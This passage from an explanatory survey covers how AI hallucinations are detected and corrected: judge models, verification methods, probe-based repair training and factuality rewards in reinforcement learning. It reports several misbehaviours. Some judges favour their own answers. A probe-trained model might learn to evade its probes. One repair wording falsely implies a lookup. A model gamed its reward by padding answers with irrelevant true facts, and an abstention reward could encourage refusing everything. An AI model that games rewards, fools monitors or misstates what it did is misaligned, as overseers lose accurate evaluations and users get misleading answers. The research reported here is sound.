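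A more direct test of judging comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions, once with answer options and once without. Nine judge models then marked the free-form answers right or wrong with no answer key. From the multiple-choice round, Goel and colleagues calculated how similar each model was to each judge, using

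κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models each answer 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, they agree 82 percent of the time by chance. If they agree 91 percent of the time, κ is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

Judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, since good models resemble good judges, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 with accuracy held constant. One judge, the largest Qwen2.5 model, marked a small Qwen2.5 model's answers correct 71 percent of the time and a large Llama model's 67 percent of the time, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on the multiple-choice version. As in Kim and colleagues' data, more capable models made more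 similar mistakes.

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found across 14 models that those which hallucinate less also tend to locate hallucinations more accurately, probably because both tasks draw on the same memory for facts. Using a weak checker is therefore a poor way to make its errors independent of the writer's. A strong checker should catch more errors overall, but a larger share of the errors it misses may be ones a strong writer also makes.

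### Judges that favour their own answers

A model judging its own writing may be biased as well as lack the knowledge to judge it correctly. In a medical evaluation described in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answer higher than the rest of the panel did. The size of the effect depended on the measure. Terra, a GPT model, gave its own answers 0.75 fewer points on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7 percent of competing answers. Terra evidently graded all answers strictly, but graded its competitors' answers more strictly than its own.

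The usual way of measuring self-preference may exaggerate it. A judge that prefers its own wrong answer may not know the right one, and would prefer the same wrong answer from anyone. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing how often a judge picks its own wrong answer with how often it picks a similarly wrong answer from another model of similar ability. Only the excess counts as self-preference. The false claim gets through whatever the cause, but the cause affects the remedy. Hiding who wrote the text wouldn't help a judge that doesn't know the right answer. It might reduce favouritism, though *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research linking self-preference to how predictable the judge finds the text, which removing a name wouldn't change.

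### Adding a second checker

If two checkers each miss 20 of 100 false claims and their misses are independent, together they miss four. But if the second checker misses 60 percent of the claims the first missed, they miss 12 together. Each checker's own miss rate is still 20 percent, so measuring them separately wouldn't reveal the problem. Detecting it requires counting the claims in the labelled sample that both checkers missed.

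Adding a second checker also increases false alarms. If each checker independently flags 5 percent of true claims, and a flag from either one counts, the pair flags nearly 10 percent of true claims. In a set of 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, the pair catches 96 of the false claims but also flags about 88 true ones, so precision falls from 64 percent with one checker to 52 percent with two.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap on a task close to a support check. Nine models from seven families read two short texts and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 pairs, the majority of 100 human labels served as the truth. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

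k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02 percent. The majority was right on 72.0 percent of pairs and the best single model on 71.8 percent. On two other sets of texts the best single model beat the panel, but identifying the best model requires labels.

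People often disagree about Kohli's test texts, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings. Yet even on the 179 pairs where at least 80 percent of the annotators agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a smaller loss, with ten open models worth about 3.5 independent judges.

### Ways to make a check more independent

Choosing a checker from another company is the easiest remedy, and it helps a little. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different ones. The three most similar pairs were all models from different companies, and the most similar was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The overlap in mistakes therefore has to be measured even when the models come from different companies.

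Access to evidence should help more. The judges tested by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues worked from memory, so a judge that shared a model's false belief would accept the error. A checker that has the source can look up the date a tramway opened instead of recalling it. It can still misread the source, though, and Kohli's judges, which were given both texts, often misread in the same way.

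*Design Loops, Not Prompts* (Marin, 2026) compared checking with and without a source. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 120 factual questions from memory, and GPT-5.5 graded the final answers. The hallucination rate was 40.0 percent without a check and 43.3 percent when Claude reviewed and revised its own answers, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the version with a source, a program compared each answer numerically with a source text and gave Claude the source to rewrite any answer it flagged. This lowered the rate to 19.2 percent.

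Only that version had access to the source, so the comparison shows the value of evidence more than the quality of Marin's own program. Giving Claude the source from the start worked better, with a rate of 5.8 percent. Marin also says that an early run with a different writing model and setup didn't show the same gain. The program only measures how close an answer is to a source, and it did no better than chance on a test of whether answers are true.

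Spot checks by people can reveal errors that all the models share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out that averaging several AI judges removes their individual quirks but leaves their common bias. In its data, the correlation between an answer's length and its wordiness rating was 0.87 for AI judges and 0.44 for people. Comparing the AI judges with each other wouldn't have exposed this. People share errors too, but less. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are equivalent to four to six independent votes.

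### A proof that detection can be impossible

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether any program, given unlimited time and computing power, could reliably determine whether a model hallucinates. They represent each possible world as the set of statements true in it, and give the detector a list of possible worlds, one of which is real. They represent the model as the set of statements it can produce, and count it as hallucinating if even one of those statements is false in the real world.

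The detector receives true statements one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears. It can check whether the model would produce a given statement and whether that statement is true in a given world on the list. After each true statement it receives, it guesses whether the model hallucinates, and it gets no feedback on its guesses. It succeeds if its guesses are correct from some point onwards, however late.

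Karbasi and colleagues prove that such a detector exists if and only if a program could work out which world is real from true examples alone. A program that knows the real world can detect hallucinations by comparing the model's statements with it. Conversely, a program with a detector can identify the real world by using true examples to rule out worlds that lack any of them, and the detector to rule out worlds that include false statements. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin's research on language learning had already shown that very few infinite lists of worlds can be told apart from true examples alone.

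A simple case shows the difficulty. Number the statements 1, 2, 3 and so on. In one possible world all of them are true, and in each of the others only the first n are true, for some n. The model asserts every statement. An adversary shows the detector statement 1 repeatedly until it concludes that the model hallucinates, as it must if only statement 1 is true. The adversary then adds statement 2 and repeats both until the detector reaches that conclusion again, then adds statement 3, and so on for ever. Every statement eventually appears, so all of them are true and the model never hallucinates, but the detector has said otherwise infinitely often. (Karbasi and colleagues' own example, in which each world consists of the multiples of one number, seems to be mistaken. The greatest common divisor of the examples eventually identifies that number. The theorem doesn't depend on it.)

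Labelled false examples remove the obstacle. If only the first n statements are true, true examples can never prove that statement n + 1 is false, but labelling that statement "false" does. In the second theorem, every possible statement eventually arrives with a correct label, so the detector waits for a statement labelled "false" that the model would produce. One will eventually arrive if and only if the model hallucinates.

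The impossibility result is weaker for practical checkers than the paper's title suggests. It concerns whether a model ever produces a falsehood, but a practical checker has to judge particular claims and may be useful even if it makes mistakes. The result also requires an infinite list of possible worlds and a detector that is never given anything labelled false. A checker that finds a museum page contradicting a claim has the kind of information that detector lacks.

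The positive result also doesn't guarantee a good checker. It relies on the right label eventually arriving, with no limit on how long that takes, and assumes the labels contain no errors. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples a detector needs and whether it can cope with wrong labels. They see the theorem as support for RLHF, but RLHF supplies preferences, and a rater who prefers a convincing falsehood has not labelled it false. The theorem does give a reason to include false claims when training a checker. The labelled sample also needs them, because recall can't be measured without them.

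### Rules instead of judgment

An essay posted on an online forum in 2026 argues that AI systems should not check what ordinary software can check exactly, such as whether a DOI leads to a record or whether a quotation appears in the cited document. Software gives the same result each time and can show which rule a reference failed, while a language model would only add uncertainty. The essay recommends using models for questions of interpretation, such as whether a passage supports a claim, and leaving consequential decisions to people.

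The essay tested the idea with a simulated rule-based checker that gave each citation 100 points and deducted some for the source's age, its web domain and certain suspicious words. In a run with about 48 genuine citations and 52 fabricated ones, the checker rejected 19, all of them fabricated. Its precision was therefore 100 percent and its recall 37 percent. The other 33 fabrications passed, including many false health claims that lacked the suspicious words.

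The simulation doesn't test the strongest part of the argument. The essay's best examples are lookups, but the simulation applied its rules to how a source looked and never checked whether it existed. The author also wrote the fabricated citations by hand, their ages differed from those of the genuine ones, and the rules targeted conspicuous misinformation. No AI checker was run on the same citations for comparison. Even the perfect precision is uncertain, because a checker that wrongly rejects 6 percent of genuine citations would have about a one-in-20 chance of accepting all 48. The author acknowledges most of these limits and calls the simulation a proof of mechanism.

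Badalova and Mayr's test of citation tools is better evidence on lookups, and its many false alarms show that software can make the same mistake repeatedly. Lookups are still the right place to start, because gaps in a database have little to do with what a language model has learned. Lookup errors should therefore overlap less with the writing model's errors than a second model's would, although none of these studies measured that. The essay also proposes a third verdict, "unresolved", for references that the software can neither confirm nor reject, so that a person can look at them.

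## Correcting an answer once an error is found

When a checker flags a sentence, the system can keep it, withdraw it or replace it. It can also discard the whole answer and have the model write a new one, or pass the sentence to a person.

When false claims are rare, most flags can be wrong, so keeping a flagged sentence makes sense more often than one might expect. When a search finds no evidence for or against a claim, a good compromise is to keep the sentence but mark it as unconfirmed.

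Regenerating the whole answer works well when the reasoning depends on a false step, because correcting only that step would leave the conclusions drawn from it. It works poorly for long lists of facts. If each of ten claims about a tramway has an independent 70 percent chance of being true, only about 3 percent of new answers will be free of errors. The same checker would find no errors in about one in 25 new answers, and 58 percent of those would still contain an error it missed.

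A human reviewer can judge conflicting sources and open a paywalled article. Human review is worth the delay for a drug dose or a legal citation, but it is too slow for a chat service that answers in seconds.

### Why withdrawing is easier than replacing

A system can withdraw the claim that the tramway opened in 1903 if there is good reason to doubt that date, but correcting it also requires finding the right year, 1901. A replacement is a second attempt at the question, so the earlier rule about guessing applies. With a penalty of three points for a false statement, a replacement is worth writing only if it is more than 75 percent likely to be true.

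Models can fall far short of this. *Features as Rewards* (February 2026) tested how Google's small open model Gemma-3-12B-IT responded to about 1.1 million of its own unsupported claims. Researchers at Goodfire, which sells tools for studying the inside of AI models, told the model that a grader had flagged each claim as a possible hallucination. When the model tried to replace a claim, another model judged that it had fixed the error 15 percent of the time. When it withdrew a claim, it did so correctly 69 percent of the time. The gap is large, though the two rates cover different claims because the model chose which response to attempt.

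A correction can introduce a new error. In one later repair, the model had invented a memoir by the comedian Marc Maron. It correctly said that the memoir didn't exist, but added that Maron had never published a book, when he had published several.

Withdrawing a claim is easier than correcting it, partly because it gives the reader less information. In another answer, the model wrote that the European Commission had blocked a merger between Siemens and Alstom in 2005. It then wrote that it knew of no such decision in that year. This counted as a success, although the reader still didn't learn that the Commission blocked the merger in 2019.

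### RARR: search first, then edit

*RARR*, short for "Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision" (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022), described an influential system for replacing claims with the help of a search. The system predates ChatGPT and can edit a passage after any model has written it.

PaLM, then one of Google's largest language models, reads the passage and writes questions covering everything in it that needs checking. For each question, the system searches Google, opens five pages and keeps the most relevant excerpt of about four sentences. PaLM then compares the answer the passage implies with the answer the excerpt implies. If they disagree, it identifies the words that need changing and rewrites the passage, altering as little as possible. The system rejects any edit that changes too much and keeps the others in the passage when it moves on to the next question. At the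 end, it attaches up to five excerpts as evidence.

In one of the demonstrations given to PaLM, a passage says that a sleeping person's breathing switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes. An article gives the interval as about two hours, so the edit changes only the number.

Searching with a question, rather than with the claim being checked, helps the system avoid favoring sources that agree with the claim. When Gao and colleagues searched for a sentence saying that California produces the most peaches, they found an article that agreed with it. When they searched for "Which state produces the most peaches?", they found a newer article that named South Carolina.

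"RARR: Researching and Revising What Language Models Say, Using Language Models" measured both how much of the edited text the evidence supported and how much of the original survived. Measuring support alone would be inadequate, because an editor could score 100 percent by replacing the passage with a copied web page. On PaLM's answers to factual questions, RARR raised the share of fully supported sentences from 35.4 to 43.4 percent, and 90 percent of the passages kept their original intent. An older editing system reached 48.3 percent but preserved the intent of only 16 percent of passages, often because it cut them to a single sentence.

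Even after RARR's edits, more than half of the sentences lacked full support. When the researchers edited 30 passages by hand until the evidence supported everything in them, they still preserved 88 percent of the text, so better editing was possible without rewriting everything.

Some of RARR's errors came from irrelevant evidence. A passage correctly said that a television series had aired on NBC, but the search found a page advertising reruns on MeTV, and the system changed the network. In a different kind of error, it corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four but left the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand. RARR also tended to keep claims for which it found no evidence. Some of these claims needed no evidence, but others were hallucinations that it should have removed.

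In 2025, *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* still used RARR as a comparison for its own system, which also revises text after writing it.

### Chain-of-Verification: asking the model again

RARR gets its corrections from the web. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) tests how well a model can correct its answers using only its own knowledge. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check its facts, answers those questions, and then revises the draft.

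The main example in "Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models" is a request for politicians born in New York. The model's draft includes Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. When asked separately where each was born, the model answers Chicago and Boston, so the final list omits both. The model evidently had the right information but didn't use it when writing the draft. On a set of similar questions, only about 17 percent of the names in the original lists were correct, while the model answered about 70 percent of the individual questions correctly.

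The model must answer the verification questions without seeing its draft, because otherwise it tends to repeat the draft's errors. Open questions such as "Where was she born?" worked better than questions that already contained the claimed answer, because models tended to agree with a suggested fact whether or not it was true.

The method worked mainly by removing false claims. In biographies by Llama 65B, an open model from Meta, the share of facts that an automatic checker rated as supported rose from 55.9 to 71.4 percent, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying these averages shows that unsupported facts per biography fell by about half, from about 7.3 to 3.5, while supported facts fell slightly, from about 9.3 to 8.8. On short factual questions with several answers, however, the model did find more correct answers, with recall rising from 38 to 46 percent.

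The version that works best for biographies also compares each new answer with the draft in a separate step, which can create errors. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' example of a contradiction this step should catch, the draft says the United States annexed Texas in 1845, and the model answers that Texas seceded from Mexico in 1836. But these are different events and both dates are correct, so a model that treated them as contradictory could remove a true statement.

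Like repeated sampling, the method can't correct an error that the model makes consistently. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes this objection for specialised fields such as engineering, where a model without outside data may confirm its own wrong answers. In the original tests, a system with web search still did better than the method on biographies of very obscure people.

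### Whether a model can correct itself

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) appeared a month after Chain-of-Verification and reported a more pessimistic result about reasoning. When models were asked to correct their answers without outside feedback, they struggled, and their performance sometimes got worse after revision.

The two results are compatible. Chain-of-Verification breaks a draft into smaller questions and hides the draft while the model answers them, which gives the model a chance to recall something it had overlooked. The method can also improve a list just by dropping doubtful names. A reasoning problem usually has one answer, so the model has to replace a wrong answer with the right one, which is harder.

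Newer models seem better at catching mistakes in their reasoning. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into models' written reasoning and let the models continue. A range of open models corrected the errors, sometimes acknowledging them and sometimes not. Even models without special training in long reasoning did this, so the researchers suggest that such training strengthens an ability models already have. *Computational Thinking Reasoning in Large Language Models*, from the same month, still calls successful self-correction rare, but it does so when motivating its own method and doesn't measure it there.

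Inserted errors may be easier for a model to detect than its own. The model's own errors consist of words it rated as likely, whereas an error added from outside may look out of place. Factual errors pose a further difficulty because a model can redo a calculation but can't work out a fact such as a stranger's birthday.

Outside information still seems to matter for factual answers from recent models. In Marin's experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 did not improve its answers by reviewing them, but it made far fewer errors when it rewrote them with a source.

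### Training a model to repair its claims

Goodfire's method falls between self-correction and correction by searching. Its probes are trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model with web search, but the system then repairs answers without searching.

One probe finds the specific items in an answer, such as names, dates and references. Another estimates how likely each item is to be a hallucination. When that estimate reaches a threshold, the model writes a short continuation that maintains, retracts or corrects the claim. Two more probes then score the repair, one for retractions and one for corrections.

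During training, the model writes 32 possible repairs for each flagged item, and reinforcement learning rewards these repairs, rather than the original answer, according to their scores. A copy of Gemma also checks that each repair is readable and specific, and repairs that fail this check receive no reward or a penalty.

Because retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, rewarding both equally could teach the model to retract everything. The researchers therefore capped the reward for a retraction at about two-thirds of that for a correction, and added an adjustable deduction to steer the model towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions. After 60 training steps, the model still favoured retraction, successfully retracting about half of the hallucinations that the probes caught and fixing fewer than 3 percent. By step 360, it retracted 36 percent and fixed 17 percent.

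Training on a probe's score also risks teaching a model to evade the probe. To reduce this risk, Goodfire ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the trained model's text. The model being trained could then raise its score only by changing what it wrote. After training, the probes worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's, which suggests that the trained model hadn't learned to hide the signal in this experiment. A model could still learn to write text that fools the probes, so this result doesn't rule out evasion under longer training.

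In use, the system inserts each repair right after the false claim, and the model continues writing from there. One answer called Babe Ruth a 12-time World Series champion, then continued "actually, let me check that" and corrected the number to seven. That wording is misleading because the model doesn't look anything up. The false claims also stay in the answer, and readers have to get through about six repairs per answer.

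### Where the 58 percent comes from

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58 percent on 999 test prompts. It wrote 32 candidate repairs for each flagged item and used the probes to choose one. Writing only one repair reduced hallucinations by about 57 percent. The prompts called for many specific details, so the original model's 17.5 hallucinations per answer are more than an ordinary question would produce. The table shows how that number fell, averaged over three training runs.

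| Stage | Hallucinations per answer | Share of the original 17.5 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model, no repairs in the text | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model, repairs placed in the text as it writes | 9.6 | 35% |
| After counting what the repairs fixed and damaged | 7.4 | 13% |

Only the 10 points in the second row come from a change in the model that lasts without the probes. The largest part, 35 points, comes from false claims that the model no longer makes once its earlier mistakes are corrected in the text. Some of those claims would have built on the earlier mistakes. Goodfire also suggests that the model becomes more careful in general after reading its own corrections. The answers contained slightly fewer checkable items, about 59 instead of 64, but this drop is too small to explain much of the fall.

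The repairs resolve far fewer errors than readers might infer from the headline figure. Of 100 hallucinations that remain in the finished system's answers, the probes catch about 56 and miss 44. The model fixes 22 percent of those it catches (about 12) and correctly retracts 36 percent (about 20), which resolves about 32 in total. It handles the other 24 badly.

The two figures have different baselines. The 32 percent is a share of the 9.6 hallucinations per answer that the complete system still writes, or about 3.1 claims. The system also retracts or "corrects" about 0.9 true claims per answer, so the net gain is 2.2 claims, or 13 percent of the original model's 17.5 hallucinations. The other 45 points of the headline figure come from hallucinations that the original model would have written and the complete system doesn't.

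Much of this benefit doesn't require the training. The original model reduced hallucinations by about 31 percent when it used the same probes and its own untrained repairs were placed in the text. It resolved only about a fifth of the errors the probes caught, so the interruptions seem to help even when the repairs are poor. Training and choosing among 32 repairs added the other 27 percentage points. Inserting similar interruptions at random places would help show how much of the benefit depends on finding actual errors.

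Training also led the model to change nearly every flagged claim, which is unsurprising since keeping a claim earned no reward. Before training, it left alone about 38 percent of the true claims that the probes had wrongly flagged. Afterwards it changed practically all of them, so a false alarm almost always damages a true statement.

A bad correction can also disrupt the rest of the answer. One answer about a real Supreme Court case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, included a retraction that denied any knowledge of such a case. The model then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had said. The researchers found this kind of breakdown in about 3 percent of answers.

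### The cost of the rewards and the choice of grader

The method's main practical advantage is that its rewards are cheap to compute. The researchers estimate that scoring the repairs with probes cost $3,818 over the first 300 training steps, based on 12.43 hours on 128 graphics processors at $2.40 an hour each. Having Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web for each repair would have cost an estimated $344,064, or about 90 times as much. That estimate assumes 32,768 repairs per step and $35 per thousand searches, and excludes Gemini's other charges. Goodfire's article gives the training cost as roughly $2,500 for 360 steps, which doesn't match the $3,818.

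The comparison also leaves out the cost of the labels used to train the probes. Gemini checked about five million items twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 repairs. At the same price, and assuming one search per request, those labels would have cost about $58,000. With that cost included, the probes would still be more than five times cheaper for this run, and a developer could reuse them in later runs without paying for the labels again.

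Asking Gemma to grade its own repairs would be even cheaper, but in an earlier version of the project, training on such grades made the model hallucinate more. Gemma's grades were also less useful than the probes for choosing among the untrained model's repairs. With 256 candidates for each error, selecting by Gemma's grades resolved about 22 percent of the caught hallucinations, compared with 34 percent for selecting with the probes. The activations therefore seem to contain information about errors that the model doesn't use well when asked to grade.

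All of these success rates depend on Gemini, which labelled the probes' training examples and graded the final answers using the same instructions and search tools. If Gemini regularly labels a certain kind of falsehood as true, the probes can learn to do the same, and the evaluation won't reveal the error. The researchers checked more than 500 examples of its labels and grades by hand, but their description of the audit gives no error rate. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in showing that information from inside a model is useful, so the 58 percent figure would be more convincing if another group confirmed it, with people grading a sample of the answers.

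## A second round of reinforcement learning that rewards true claims

Goodfire scored the model's repairs during reinforcement learning, and the model's first attempts at an answer hardly improved. A second round can score the first attempts instead.

Two teams, each led by a researcher named Chen, have described this training in detail. Chen and colleagues at the University of Washington trained the two small Qwen3 models mentioned earlier. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, describes training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The Meta team says other recent attempts, such as KnowRL, kept to short questions, where a program can compare the answer with a known one. A biography has no known answer to compare it with, so both teams had to use a checker to calculate the reward.

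### How the training works

The first step is to find questions that need factual answers. Both teams started with WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. The Washington team had GPT-4.1 pick out the conversations with checkable facts. The Meta team tried something similar, found the selection too noisy, and had Llama 4 write 7,000 new questions modelled on real ones. The team used 3,000 for fine-tuning on examples and about 4,000 for RL.

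Next, the checker needs evidence. For each question, the Washington team searched Google before training, using the answer already in WildChat, and saved up to ten pages. It dropped questions with fewer than three pages. The Meta team searched during training.

The model then writes several rollouts for the same question (four in Meta's case), the checker examines each one, and a formula turns the verdicts into a reward. An update makes the better rollouts more likely, subject to a KL penalty. The cycle repeats with new questions. The Washington team also tested general skills such as mathematics and coding during training, and stopped if any score dropped by more than 10 percent.

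### GRPO in numbers

Both teams made the updates with a method called *Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO. It judges each rollout against the others written for the same question, so it doesn't need a second large model to predict what a typical score would be. The result of that comparison is the rollout's *advantage*:

A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

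Suppose two of eight rollouts receive a reward of 1 and six receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each successful rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each failed one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the successful rollouts and lowers it for every token in the failed ones, in proportion to these advantages. A cap on the change per update keeps one unusual group from moving the model very far.

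A rare success counts for more. If only one rollout in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.65. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing. (Meta's version subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the first group would get 0.75 and −0.25.)

A single advantage applies to the whole rollout, so if an answer about tramways has nine true sentences but fails because of one wrong date, the true sentences become less likely too. Training can still work because, over many rollouts, a false sentence appears in failed answers more often than a true one does.

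### Meta's reward and the short answer

The Meta team built its reward on VeriScore, the method that splits an answer into claims and searches for evidence on each. If an answer makes T claims and the evidence supports F of them, the reward is

F / (T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0).

The first term is close to factual precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards answers that a language model rates as better overall. The weights λ and μ set how much the last two terms count. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

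The tramway answer shows why the reward needs more than precision. Seven of its ten claims are true, so its first term is 7/11, or 0.636. If the model deletes everything except two true sentences, the first term rises to 2/3, or 0.667. Precision alone therefore gives the cut version a higher score. The detail term gives the full answer an extra 0.98λ, which reverses the order once λ exceeds about 0.03. The judge can also reverse the order without the detail term. With μ at 0.1, the full answer scores 0.736 if the judge prefers it to the original model's answer, while the cut answer stays at 0.667 if it loses that comparison.

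The team added 1 to T only to avoid dividing by zero, but this also usefully favors longer answers when their claims are true. A perfect one-claim answer scores 0.5 on the first term, while a perfect ten-claim answer scores 0.91. Adding a claim raises the expected first term whenever its chance of being true exceeds the answer's current score, F / (T + 1). For the tramway answer, that threshold is 64 percent. With λ at 0.1, it falls to about 56 percent, so the model gains by including less certain claims.

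The team trained several models, each with a different version of the reward. The figures below are averages over six sets of questions that call for long factual answers. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
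| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model with the best factual scores wrote the least popular answers. It had learned to pad them with general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, the team asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could say more about immigration law. It then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law, so a checker that scores only whether claims are true would rate the answer highly.

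This is reward hacking, though not in the form the team had expected. They had warned that rewarding precision alone would shorten answers, yet the precision-only model made more supported claims than the original. The added 1 may partly explain this, since it penalises very short answers.

The team chose the reward with only precision and the judge for its main model, so the detail term in the published formula had a weight of zero. Precision rose from 45.0 to 68.1 percent, which means the share of unsupported claims fell from 55.0 to 31.9 percent, a relative drop of 42 percent. Supported claims per answer rose by 23 percent.

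The team also tried *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers collected beforehand. It reached 67.8 percent precision, almost the same as RL, but its win rate was only 37.8 percent. This comparison slightly favours RL, because the team picked the DPO pairs for precision, while the RL reward also used a judge. It is fairer to compare DPO with the precision-only RL model. That model still did better than DPO, but by a smaller margin, with 69.7 percent precision and a 43.5 percent win rate.

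Automatic graders produced all of these results, and no person checked the answers. The Meta team cites an estimate that human checking costs $4 per answer. The team used different models for training and evaluation, but both sets of factual scores rely on VeriScore's method, so a weakness in that method could inflate both.

### Existing reasoning models on long answers

Before training its own model, the Meta team ran the same six tests on DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. R1's precision was 44.7 percent, compared with 55.0 percent for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning. QwQ's was 38.3 percent, compared with 51.4 percent for Qwen-2.5-32B.

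This comparison is better evidence than Li and Ng's that reasoning models hallucinate more, because it includes no distilled models. OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims overall, both true and false. QwQ fits that pattern, with an average of 27.3 supported claims against 21.9 for its counterpart. R1 doesn't fit it, since it made fewer supported claims than V3 and still had lower precision.

GPT-4o still rated R1's answers above V3's 55 percent of the time, and QwQ's above its counterpart's 68 percent of the time. A judge of general quality can evidently rate an answer higher even when it contains more errors.

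### All or nothing

The Washington team used the simpler all-or-nothing reward described earlier, called *binary retrieval-augmented reward* (Binary RAR). An answer that contradicts the retrieved passages anywhere earns 0, so adding true statements can't make up for an error.

On long answers, the hallucination rate of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 fell from 61.9 to 37.5 percent, the 39 percent relative drop mentioned earlier. On short questions where the model could say "I don't know", the share of wrong answers fell from 60.6 to 27.6 percent, a relative drop of 54 percent.

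For comparison, the team also trained the same model with other rewards. The long-form rate rose to 65.4 percent when the reward was a language model's rating of general quality. This is similar to the worry about human feedback, except that a language model does the rating. When the team corrected a factual error in one sample answer, its rating rose by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

With VeriScore as the reward, the long-form rate fell to 40.6 percent, nearly as far as with Binary RAR. The two models differed more on short questions and on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers to everyday requests. The VeriScore model still gave wrong answers to 42.3 percent of the short questions, and its AlpacaEval score dropped from 54.7 to 42.2, while the Binary RAR model scored 53.9. But the VeriScore reward apparently lacked the preference term that Meta had added to prevent this kind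 of drop, so the result is weak evidence of how Meta's full formula would perform.

The stopping rule also complicates the comparison. The VeriScore model's loss on AlpacaEval is 22.8 percent, more than double the rule's limit, so the team evidently didn't apply the rule to that model. If training had stopped sooner, the VeriScore model might have kept more of its quality but removed fewer errors. And because the team used general benchmarks to decide when to stop, Binary RAR's good results on those benchmarks are partly due to selection.

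The most encouraging result was on biographies, where the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model therefore made about 16 fewer false claims per biography.

To find out which part of the design mattered, the team tested three other rewards: a pass-or-fail version of VeriScore, the share of claims without contradictions, and a rating from 0 to 10 by the checker. Each lowered the quality of the answers, because the model learned to write in a style the checker favoured or to offer true statements of little relevance. The team concludes that the reward has to be binary and judge the whole answer.

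Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), a third group, at Peking University and the electronics company Xiaomi, found less difference. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, they gave long answers a reward of 1 only if sources supported every claim, with small deductions for garbled or uninformative text. When they replaced the all-or-nothing part with the share of supported claims, factual precision was slightly higher, but the advantage was smaller when they compared the number of answers with no errors. Whether partial credit does harm probably depends on the rest of the reward.

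### When "I don't know" earns more than a guess

The earlier rule about guessing can be written for any reward. If a right answer earns R, a wrong one W and an abstention A, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right exceeds

(A − W) / (R − W).

*TruthRL*, by Wei and colleagues, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. With these values, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50 percent likely to be right. Wang and colleagues gave 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for an error.

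| Reward for short answers | Right | Abstain | Wrong | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| TruthRL, abstention penalised | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 25% |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| TruthRL, abstention rewarded | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 75% |
| Binary RAR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

With a threshold of 100 percent, even a good guess scores no higher than "I don't know". Under Binary RAR alone, a model could get the maximum reward by declining every question.

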